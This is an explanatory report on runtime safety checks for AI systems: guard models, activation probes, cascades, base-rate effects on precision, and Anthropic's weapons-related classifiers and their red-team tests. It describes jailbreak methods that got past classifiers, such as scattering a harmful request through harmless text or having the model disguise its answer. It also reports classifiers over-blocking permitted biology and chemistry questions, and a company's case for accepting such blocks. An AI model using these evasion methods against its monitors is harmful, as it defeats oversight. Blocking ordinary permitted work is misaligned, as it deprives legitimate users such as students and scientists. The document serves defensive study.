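# Runtime checks on AI prompts, outputs and tool calls, and on sources before publication

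## What a runtime check does and how its errors are counted

A runtime check is a test that a program or a person applies to a single item in an AI system while the system is running. The item can be a user's prompt, the model's answer, one claim or reference inside that answer, or a tool call, which is an action the model requests from other software, such as running a command or publishing a file. A check either passes the item or flags it as possibly bad. A check is called a gate if its flag can stop the item from reaching the next step. Much of the research literature calls runtime checks "guardrails" or "monitors".

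Developers add runtime checks because training alone does not make a model dependable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google DeepMind built checks around its Gemini models because companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers still get past the training. A check works from outside the model, so its owner can add or tighten it without retraining. It will also stop some good material and miss some bad material, and much of the difficulty lies in how those errors add up over a day's traffic.

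### Where checks sit

Suppose a user asks an AI system to write a short item about the recall of a blood-pressure medicine and post it on a website. The first check examines the prompt and can reject the request before the model does any work. The system then searches the web and passes several pages to the model. The main danger at this stage is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page or file to make the model follow instructions that did not come from the user. A check here can discard a suspicious page or restrict the system to known sites from the start. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives lists of permitted web addresses as an example of such a restriction.

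A check can monitor the model's internal computation while it writes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, built at the company Reflection AI, that produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can raise a flag mid-sentence. When the draft is ready, the model issues a tool call to the website's publishing software, which is the last point at which a check can prevent the action. The software sends back a tool result, which may itself contain injected text and needs the same scrutiny as a web page. The model then sends its output, the reply to the user. A check on the output can compare the whole text with the pages behind it, but this adds a delay because the check has to wait for the text. If the publishing tool only files a draft, an editor or a program can still look up the claims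 and references before publication.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), reduces these positions to before, during and after the model's processing. That division suits a chatbot, but an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, repeatedly makes calls and receives results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) therefore sorts checks by whether they come before, during or after an action is executed.

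A check can block a flagged item, rewrite it, attach a warning or send it to a person. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Oracle, uses four responses: let the item through, let it through with feedback that the model can act on, hold it until the user approves, or stop it. If several checks return different verdicts on one item, the strictest one applies. The tool-call check in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) returns corrective feedback and lets the model try again. Once the retries run out, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, giving them the full history. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with execute, ask or refuse, so that doubtful actions are treated differently from forbidden ones.

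### Kinds of detector

Fixed rules are patterns or conditions in code, such as a list of forbidden commands. They take almost no compute and always give the same verdict on the same input. Kachuee and colleagues prefer them wherever code can decide the question, such as whether one agent may send messages to another. They do badly when telling good from bad depends on meaning. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for agents that go rogue, a rule-based detector caught 86% of the rogue runs but flagged 78% of the proper ones. A language model judging the runs caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the proper ones.

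A database lookup compares the item with an outside record. For example, a program can test whether a reference's DOI (the permanent identifier of a published work) works. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that this test wrongly flagged 4% of correct references but caught only 22% of faulty ones. It misses some because a faulty reference can have a working DOI that belongs to another paper.

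A trained classifier has learned from labelled examples to sort text into classes, usually with a score. Guard models are trained classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Some are language models and others are smaller classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard is a guard model that appears often in the research.

A general-purpose language model can also serve as judge without special training. The developer gives it the item and a written instruction, then takes the verdict from its reply. Judges can assess meaning, and the developer can apply a new policy by rewriting the instruction, but every verdict requires a model call and the verdicts can be unstable. When Kim and colleagues reworded the instruction for four models, the share of correct references each model flagged changed by 10 to 37 percentage points. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*,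 an experiment by the company Mozilla.ai, a small judge model checked the same tool calls three times. Agreement between runs had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token on the way to its answer. For a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the basic version in Kramár and colleagues computes

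score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

where *w* is one list of weights that the developer fits to labelled examples. The probe flags the text when the score passes a set value. The model has already computed the activations, so the extra cost is tiny. The averaging is a weakness, though, because a short harmful passage hardly moves the mean of a very long text. In the Gemini tests this probe missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. A more elaborate probe, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of tokens, missed 3%.

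### Three questions behind the word "safe"

People use "safe" to mean that content is harmless, that an action is authorized, or that a claim is true and supported by a source. A detector for one of these may be useless for another. If the item about the medicine recall gives the wrong batch number, a content filter will not catch the error because the wording is harmless, and publication is authorized because the user asked for it. If the batch number is right but the model also deletes last week's recall notice to make room, the text is true but nobody approved the deletion.

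*AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that erases every file on a computer. A content moderator's verdict on the command will vary with the surrounding text, but the important fact is that nobody can undo it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that one version of Llama Guard flagged 85% of a curated set of policy violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable items. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attempts to hijack an agent with injected text, it flagged 54% of attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable items. A buyer who knew only the first result would have expected it to miss about 15 of every 100 attacks, but it missed 46.

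There are two kinds of truth check for citations. An existence check establishes that a cited work is real and correctly identified, while a support check establishes that it says what the text claims. Kim and colleagues measure only the checking of bibliographic details, so a real paper that contradicts the sentence citing it would pass.

### From error rates to precision

Testers measure a check by running it on items whose true status is known independently. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of good items that the check wrongly flags. If the check blocks the items it flags, this is also the false-block rate. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of bad items that the check lets through. The detection rate, *d*, which many papers call recall, is one minus the miss rate.

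Neither rate tells the person who handles the flags how many of them are right. That share is the precision, and it depends on a third quantity, the base rate *b*: the share of all items that are bad before any check. Out of *N* items, *bN* are bad, and the check flags *dbN* of these. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are good, and the check flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of these. Divide the correct flags by all flags, and *N* cancels:

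precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a check with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% screens 10,000 messages, of which 1% are unsafe. It flags 90 of the 100 unsafe messages and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so 90 of its 288 flags are correct, a precision of 31%. Perfect detection would raise precision to only 34%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 48%.

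*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, twenty of which come from intruders. Even if a detector catches all twenty, its false-positive rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are genuine. Axelsson thought security staff would soon learn to ignore such unreliable alarms altogether, even if they had time to look into every one.

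### Why test scores do not predict the load of false flags

Published evaluations often lead with a single summary figure, such as accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are. Both figures depend on the share of bad items in the test set, and many test builders aim for about half. The table shows results for the check from the worked example, with the same *d* and *f*, over 10,000 messages at four base rates.

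| Unsafe messages | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% | 0.94 | 94.0% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% | 0.87 | 97.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 0.46 | 97.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% | 0.08 | 98.0% |

The check is the same in every row. Its F1 is half as high on traffic with 1% unsafe messages as on a balanced test, but its accuracy is higher. On that traffic, a check that never flagged anything would have an even higher accuracy, 99%.

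In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector they tested themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a random attack higher than a random harmless session about 88% of the time. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

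Two detectors with nearly the same F1 can also differ widely in how many harmless texts they flag. In the Mozilla.ai experiment's test on instructions planted in e-mails, which used equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts, the detectors PIGuard and Sentinel had F1 scores of 0.86 and 0.87. Their precision and detection rates imply that PIGuard flagged roughly 26% of the harmless texts and Sentinel 6%. Sometimes the ranking of detectors reverses when the assumed share of fakes changes. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, an ensemble looked better than a single detector, but when the calculation assumed that 1% of images were fake, precision was 13% for the ensemble and 57% for the single detector.

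Even with the right base rate, the forecast can still be wrong, because *f* also varies with which good items come through. Kramár and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a prompt-injection detector that reached an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security topics from public collections. A test set can also overstate the rate for ordinary traffic. Alfano and colleagues set their detector to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions, and it flagged 0.56% of everyday coding sessions. A false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the traffic it was measured on.

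An error rate also needs a unit, such as the passage or the session. If a check flags 0.1% of harmless passages and a session contains 50 passages, about 5% of harmless sessions will get at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Alfano and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

### Thresholds and cascades

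Classifiers and probes give each item a score, and the operator sets a threshold to flag any item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more bad items but also flags more good ones. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate and a false-positive rate of 100%. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold.

Alfano and colleagues report two points on such a curve, for isolated requests about hacking. At the stricter setting, their detector caught 67.6% of harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. At the looser setting, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%. If 100 requests in 10,000 were harmful, the looser setting would catch 11 more of them and wrongly flag about 370 more harmless requests. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Some detectors have no good setting. Shire and Kim tried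 every threshold on three kinds of detector and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless security prompts. The lowest rate any of the three reached on those prompts averaged about 23%. They suspect the detectors had learned the wrong features, a problem that changing the threshold can't fix.

A cascade eases the trade-off by spending more effort on fewer items. A first check that takes little effort runs on everything with a loose threshold, and a second that takes more effort runs only on what the first flags or cannot settle. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, if the first check catches 98% of the unsafe messages and has a false-positive rate of 10%, it passes on 98 unsafe and 990 safe messages. If the second check catches 95% of those unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, about 93 correct flags and 50 false ones remain.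 Precision is 65% and the detection rate is 93%, both better than with the single check, although the second check runs on only 11% of the traffic. Much of the gain comes from the higher base rate of unsafe messages at the second stage, which is 9%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points to checking only high-value decisions as another way to raise the base rate.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds in their cascade. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, prompts that score above the upper one are flagged, and a language model judges the rest. With a probe in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

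The calculation for the 10,000 messages is optimistic because it assumes that the second check is as accurate on messages the first got wrong as on any others. In the Gemini tests, both probes and language models raised far more false flags on harmless questions about security than on ordinary prompts. When both stages make mistakes on the same messages, the second removes fewer of the errors. The second check also can't catch an unsafe message that the first has already passed.

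## Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related prompts and answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers trained from a written policy to block prompts and answers that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successor, a cascade that needs much less compute. Nearly all members of both teams worked at Anthropic, which ran most of the tests itself.

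The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, where a single way of prompting gets detailed answers to almost any harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions and cannot tell when an answer is wrong. A trick that works on one question in ten is of little use to that person. The tests therefore measure how many questions one method can get through, as well as how many individual prompts get past the classifiers.

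### Training a classifier from a written policy

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, lists forbidden and permitted categories of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining school chemistry and listing common medicines. The permitted list also contains some plainly harmful subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier screens only for weapons-related content and other safeguards deal with the rest.

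A version of Claude that does not refuse requests writes prompts for every category, then writes harmless and harmful answers to them. A second model call removes any remaining refusals. The team creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless text from contractors. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list of categories, generate new examples and retrain, without collecting data by hand.

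Adding examples generated from the permitted list improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%, even though the training data already included the contractors' harmless text. This is probably because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without flagging too much of it.

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both language models with extra training. The input classifier checks the prompt, and the output classifier checks the answer as it streams piece by piece to the user's screen. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

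To train the output classifier, the team gives each answer of *T* tokens a label *y*, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. If *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, training minimizes

loss = *L*(*y*, *p*₁) + *L*(*y*, *p*₂) + … + *L*(*y*, *p*_T) + *λR*

where *L* is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one. The last term, *R*, measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and *λ* sets its weight. During training the team gradually replaces *p*ₜ with the highest estimate so far. That matches how the check works in use, since the system cannot take back a decision to stop. One spike early in a harmless answer then counts as an error at every later token.

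A streaming check can also stop an answer too late. Sharma and colleagues examined the part of each blocked answer that a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped it. In 1.17% of attack attempts, that part already contained harmful information. During the human tests, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found a fault in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

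### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weak points. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours, by the team's estimate, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody submitted a single method that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude alone, 2% with an input classifier, and 0.5% with classifiers on both inputs and outputs.

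The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the red-teaming result provides little evidence of how a system with an acceptable false-positive rate would perform.

To make a usable version, the team lengthened the permitted list and built the classifiers from a smaller model. It also reset the thresholds, searching for the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits on public collections of chats and harmless prompts. This version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Compute rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19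 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

The 3,000 hours of human attacks were on a different version, but Anthropic did run a public demonstration in February 2025. It had eight questions on chemical weapons, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. The system held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The attackers had two advantages they would not have in real life: an automatic grader showed them immediately which answers counted, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

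### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking the prompt and the answer separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a longer harmless text, where the input classifier missed it. Others got Claude to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt, which the output classifier didn't check. These methods also made Claude less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the difference between the two methods worried them because it suggested that attackers could find others that reduced Claude's capability even less.

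Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which examines each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange classifier ran a larger model over every answer, so the checks used 50% more compute than before.

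A small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one. This cascade, together with newer models and more efficient software, cut the cost of the checks to less than a fifth of what it had been. The team then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations.

Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over the latest 16 tokens during training, rather than over the whole text as in the basic version described earlier. They use a similar moving average when the probe is running. A single odd token then has little effect, but a run of suspicious ones stands out wherever it occurs. The probe draws on every layer of the model, and using fewer layers made it worse.

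The training also deals with a difficulty that any streaming check has. Two answers can begin with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. The team therefore weights each token's error by

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*_T))

where *z*ₜ is the smoothed score at token *t*, before its conversion to a probability. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so it can score the opening as harmless without penalty. A high score inside a harmless answer gets a lot of weight, which makes false positives expensive during training.

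For a medium-sized open model, the team estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system judges those exchanges by a combined score, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two stages make partly different mistakes. On red-team data, their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and combining them caught more attacks than either did alone.

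Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. It scored real traffic without acting on it, and flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that got the model to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. The paper compares the four designs as follows.

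| System | Compute for the checks (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The compute column compares the checks with each other. The clearest gain of the redesign is the drop in compute relative to running the model itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

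It is less clear how much the new architecture reduced refusals. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but a later build of the same two-classifier design, shown in the first row of the table, refused only 0.073%. The final system refuses about a third less than that build and slightly more than either of the two designs in between. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore seems to have come from something other than the new architecture, such as different thresholds or the small sample in 2025.

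The 0.05% figure counts correct and false flags together, so it doesn't measure precision either. At that rate, the system flags five queries in every 10,000. If only one of those 10,000 were harmful and the system caught it, the other four flags would be false.

The robustness figures are based on small counts. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to turn up 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but by chance alone would turn up one or none about 12% of the time. The teams of attackers, the questions and the rewards also changed between tests. And specialists may find flaws that a reward program misses. Nobody in the program broke the two-stage cascade with a universal jailbreak, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

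### Why specialist science gets more false flags

Sharma and colleagues also tested the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless chemistry questions from two sets. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of those in MMLU, a large collection of school and university exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which specialists wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. In 1,000 everyday chemistry-related conversations from a public collection, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

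The team's explanation is that a classifier has to understand difficult chemistry to see that it is harmless. A small model can recognize the vocabulary of synthesis and purification without understanding the question. At 20% robustness, larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on both exam sets. That level is low, so the comparison shows a trend but not the rate a chemist should expect from a strict production gate.

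Replacing a classifier with a probe may bring back some false positives. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In the final system, most of those flags only lead to a second check, but the probe still supplies more than half of the combined score.

These false blocks barely affect the average refusal rate over all traffic. If one conversation in 200 involved chemistry as hard as GPQA's, a false-block rate of 26% on those conversations would add only 0.13 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. Yet a chemist who asked 20 such questions a day would have about five blocked every day, while someone who asked 20 ordinary questions a day, at a block rate of 0.38%, would have one blocked about every two weeks. This supports the objection that a low average can hide a heavy burden on working scientists,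 who are also among the people with the most to gain from a capable model. Exam questions are an imperfect stand-in for a laboratory's real queries, but OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, acknowledges that its own standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

### False blocks on the 2026 models

The burden became much more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Earlier classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry, and added classifiers for cyberattacks and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of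 sessions on average. That figure covers all the classifiers and counts sessions, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 0.05% of queries. Like the earlier figure, it is an average over users, most of whom never ask about biology.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, gives an idea of how often Fable 5 would have blocked a biology student. The test used 120 harmless MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

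| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Fifteen questions give only a rough rate for each subject, and the overall 36% depends on which subjects the tester picked, but the pattern is clear. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The test ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a block appeared as an error message instead of an answer from Opus. One such error can stop a larger job shared by several agents.

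According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months. The test instead treats the blocks as errors by a classifier that cannot tell coursework from research. The false positives of June 2026 therefore have a different cause from those of 2025, when a classifier misjudged hard chemistry that its policy permitted. In 2026 the policy itself covered the school syllabus, so a larger classifier following the same policy would have blocked the material about giraffes just as reliably.

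The press reported the blocks within a day of the launch, and The News International put them in a headline, *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologized for a separate safeguard on the same model, which restricted requests about developing advanced AI and was invisible to users. Anthropic agreed to make it visible, and a spokesperson warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Visibility matters both for fairness and for measuring how well a safeguard works, because users can't report a false block they don't know about.

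In August Anthropic rewrote the constitution to set out permitted uses in detail, took comments from outside experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now mostly get through. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the change as a careful bet. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

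The term "false positive" is ambiguous. Anthropic's documentation for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a harmless school biology question that gets blocked counts as a false positive after the August change. A blocked question from a chemist designing a cancer drug does not, because the policy covers molecular design, though the chemist would still consider the block a mistake. A company can therefore report a falling false-positive rate while the researchers with the greatest need see little improvement.

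Anthropic's main reply to the objection is that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find elsewhere, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so it accepts many false blocks to avoid one miss. It also argues that harmful and legitimate requests are hard to tell apart from their text. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on snake venom. People who intend harm can present their work as ordinary research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Anthropic cut off several users who had got around its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work, although it did not know whether they were trying to make a weapon.

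The argument justifies caution, but that caution still hinders honest researchers. Falling back to a weaker model is better than refusing, though it withholds the strongest model from the very work scientists would want it for. If the text of a request isn't enough to determine whether it is harmful, a better classifier can help only up to a point, and beyond that it would help to know who is asking.

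In 2025 Anthropic let some users work without the weapons classifiers after manually reviewing their organization and its information security. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards suited to research. At that point the program had enrolled its first participants, and only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded the program and biomedical organizations could apply, while Fable 5.2 kept strong biology safeguards for everyone else.

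## Open-weight guard models on common tests

Anthropic's classifiers run only inside its own services. Developers who use other models can download and run an open-weight guard model, one whose maker has published the trained parameters. Most of these guards cover a broad policy, from hate speech to privacy, and judge whether text is harmful rather than whether an agent's action is authorized. Because anyone can run them, researchers can compare many guards on the same texts.

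### From a policy to a verdict

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern for most later guards. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on about 14,000 labelled examples. The input contains a policy that lists and describes the forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer. Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a code for the category.

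The score comes from the way language models produce text. Before each word, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the guard's score is

score = P("unsafe" | policy, conversation)

and the operator can set a threshold on it. Many published comparisons ignore the score and take the word the model writes, which amounts to a threshold of about 50%. Two guards that are equally good at ranking texts by harm can then get very different results, because one of them gives higher scores across the board.

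### Later designs

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that guards that take the policy as part of their input often remain tied to the categories they learned in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) is meant to apply any policy the operator writes, and it reasons in text before giving a verdict. The operator can change a rule without retraining, but has to wait for the reasoning each time. Compressing the reasoning can shorten the wait. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard to replace its written arguments with 32 special tokens that it processes all at once. It ran 19 times faster than the guard it learned from, and it can still write out an approximation of the reasoning on request.

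Other guards check an answer while the main model is still generating it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in two versions, one that generates its verdict as text and one that scores every token as it arrives. It also has a third label, "controversial", for text that some operators would block and others would allow. Both versions are separate language models, so they require additional memory and computing power.

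PGuard, also from Alibaba, avoids the second model by working from the main model's activations, much like the probes described earlier. According to *PGuard* (2026), it combines activations from several layers into one list of numbers *h*ₜ for each token. One version also keeps running averages of the activations,

*m*ₜ = *αh*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*m*ₜ₋₁

where *α* sets how quickly earlier tokens fade. It keeps several averages with different values of *α*, so that both a short burst of harmful text and a slow build-up affect the result. A small classifier then gives a probability for each category. The averages raised F1 on answers from 0.80 to 0.83 with one main model and from 0.82 to 0.86 with another. On a main model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced output speed by 0.8% to 2.3%, depending on the version and the length of the input.

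Of the unsafe answers PGuard caught, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text, early enough to stop most of the harm. Some of those flags may be reactions to a harmful question rather than to the answer, since the main model's activations reflect both.

The smallest guards are encoders, models that process a whole text at once and output labels instead of generating text. An encoder produces a verdict in one pass, while a guard that writes out its reasoning needs one pass for every token it writes.

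### Eighteen guards on the same texts

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., August 2026) compared 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Four reasoning models, two of them edited to remove their tendency to refuse, answered the prompts. The team kept 5,000 answers with their reasoning traces, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Three large language models labelled everything by majority vote. People then relabelled a sample of 1,000 items, and their labels agreed with the models' labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84.

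A model's reasoning trace can be harmful even when its answer is not. One model, asked how to hide mace from airport security, described methods in its reasoning and then refused to answer. Traces were also the hardest texts for the guards to judge, with an average F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.71 on answers and 0.76 on prompts.

The guards in these averages make opposite mistakes. Google's ShieldGemma is strict. It catches much of the unsafe text but wrongly flags a lot of safe text. Llama Guard 4 is lenient. YuFeng-XGuard, another Alibaba guard, had the most balanced errors on traces and answers. The table shows their results on answers.

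| Guard | F1 | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters (strict) | 0.58 | at most 42% | at least 34% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion (lenient) | 0.63 | 37% to 54% | at most about 30% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8 billion (balanced) | 0.86 | 10.6% | 14.8% |

The ranges in the first two rows follow from each guard's F1, the share of answers that were unsafe (45%), and whether the guard's detection rate was above or below its precision. A check that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.62 on this set, which is higher than ShieldGemma's and almost the same as Llama Guard 4's.

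YuFeng-XGuard missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.8% of safe ones. PolyGuard was the most balanced guard on prompts, missing 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 9.1% of safe ones. Even these error rates would be hard to accept in ordinary use. If 100 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, YuFeng-XGuard would catch 89 of them and wrongly flag about 1,460 others, a precision of 6%. Precision would probably be higher in practice, because some of the safe answers in TRACE are replies to harmful prompts and are harder to judge than everyday text.

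The guards' explanations would be little help to a person reviewing those flags. Wu and colleagues compared the explanations with the passages that justified each label, and the best guard scored only 0.15 for word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice. Most guards also did much worse when attackers disguised a harmful request.

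YuFeng-XGuard's lead may partly reflect familiarity with the test material. TRACE takes its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, which shares five authors with YuFeng-XGuard. *PGuard* reports that YuFeng-XGuard scored 0.91 on S-Eval answers, compared with 0.79 for the version of Qwen3Guard that writes its verdicts. On the other seven sets of answers, both averaged 0.88.

Islam and colleagues give more direct evidence that training data matters. They trained the same design on three datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the version trained on ToxicChat had an F1 of 0.84, and the other two had 0.69 and 0.70. The datasets define unsafe content differently, so a guard's score partly measures how closely its training labels agree with the test's.

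### Whether a guard needs to reason

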